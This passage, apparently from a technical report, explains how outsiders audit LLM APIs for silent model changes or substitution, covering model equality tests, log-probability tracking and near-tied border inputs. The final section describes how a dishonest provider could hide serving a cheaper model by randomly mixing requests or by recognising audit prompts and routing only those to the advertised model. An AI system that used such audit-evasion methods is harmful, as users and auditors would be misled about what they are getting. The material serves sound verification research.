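| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| The same model with 4-bit weights | 100% |
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% |

The test could reliably detect a model from another developer, but it detected 8-bit weights hardly more often than it raised a false alarm.

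Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They accepted a version if it matched Meta's published weights at either of two common precisions. The false alarm rate was at most 1% per version, so the expected number of false alarms was below one. Each audit cost at most $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers in the study, and all of its versions passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

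A version can be flagged even if it is not a cheaper model. Every model from the provider Perplexity failed, and the example replies from its Llama 3 8B were less varied than the reference replies. A lower temperature than requested, hidden instructions or an error in the provider's software could also produce this pattern.

Nobody outside the company has reference weights for a closed model, so outsiders can only compare new replies with older ones from the same interface. This can reveal a change, but not that the company was serving the wrong model from the start.

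Regular monitoring also accumulates false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 a year for an unchanged model. Confirming each alarm with a second, independent test would reduce this to about one a year. The second test needs its own reference replies, so the outsider has to store enough for both tests before the model changes.

### Log-probability tracking and border inputs

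When an interface returns log-probabilities, they can reveal much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token at regular intervals and test whether the average log-probabilities have shifted. They report detecting changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

The method needs few queries because a single log-probability carries much more information than a single word. Suppose that a change raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. An outsider who counts words needs about 39,000 replies before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% false alarm rate. The same change raises the log-probability by 0.02. If repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 0.01, about four before the change and four after it are enough.

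For text-only access, the same group proposed *border inputs* in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). These are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by $\Delta$, and other tokens are negligible, the model picks the first with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature. Suppose that a prompt is exactly tied and a small change to the model raises $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.5%, and detecting that would take more than 150,000 replies in each period. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%, and about 20 replies in each period are enough. For a prompt where $\Delta$ starts at 3, the same change would have no visible effect at the low temperature, because the first token would win practically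 every time before and after.

An outsider can find border inputs by sending many short prompts several times each at a low temperature and keeping those that produce two different first tokens. This does not work on models that reject a temperature setting or always reason before answering. The outsider should measure each chosen prompt again before using it as a baseline, because some will by chance have looked more evenly balanced than they are.

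Highly sensitive tests also raise false alarms. New hardware or software can slightly change the model's calculations without any change to the weights, and that may be enough to change the result of a near-tie. Repeated measurements over several days show how much the results normally vary, but they cannot distinguish new weights from a permanent change of hardware. An outsider who wants to know whether the answers have become worse should follow up an alarm by testing the model on the kinds of questions they normally ask.

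### Providers that conceal a substitution

A dishonest provider can serve the advertised model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest. If a random share $s$ of requests goes to the cheaper model, the distance that Gao and colleagues measure becomes

$$D\bigl(P,(1-s)P+sQ\bigr)=s^2D(P,Q)$$

When 20% of requests are diverted, the distance is only 4% of its full value. Cai and colleagues tested this with 70-billion-parameter Llama models and their 8-bit versions. At a 20% substitution rate, the test detected the mixture no more often than it raised false alarms. For smaller models, it detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, even when that version produced every reply.

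Collecting more replies can counter random mixing. The test's random error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of replies, so detecting a distance 25 times smaller takes roughly 25 times as many. An audit that originally cost $1 would still cost only about $25. Training a classifier to recognise the altered model's style is less promising. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained on 10,000 replies per version distinguished quantised models from the originals no better than guessing.

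Collecting more replies will not expose a substitution if the provider recognises the audit. The provider could look for benchmark questions or repeated prompts, send them to the advertised model, and use the cheaper one for everything else. Model equality tests and methods based on border inputs are both vulnerable because they repeat the same prompts many times, and short, odd prompts are even easier to spot.

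An auditor can make a test harder to recognize by using new prompts that resemble ordinary work and sending them at irregular times from several accounts. But this weakens the test, because spreading requests over more prompts leaves fewer pairs of replies to the same prompt. With 250 requests, ten replies to each of 25 prompts give 1,125 such pairs, while two replies to each of 125 prompts give only 125. Manipulation-proof auditing does not solve the problem either, because it relies on catching contradictory answers, and a language model can answer the same question differently without having changed.

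Stronger guarantees require the provider's cooperation. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Cai and colleagues see more promise in *trusted execution environments*, secure parts of a processor that can certify which program they are running. Successive certificates could show that a closed model's weights have not changed, without revealing them. They could show that the weights belong to the advertised model only if the provider had committed to a digital fingerprint of them beforehand.
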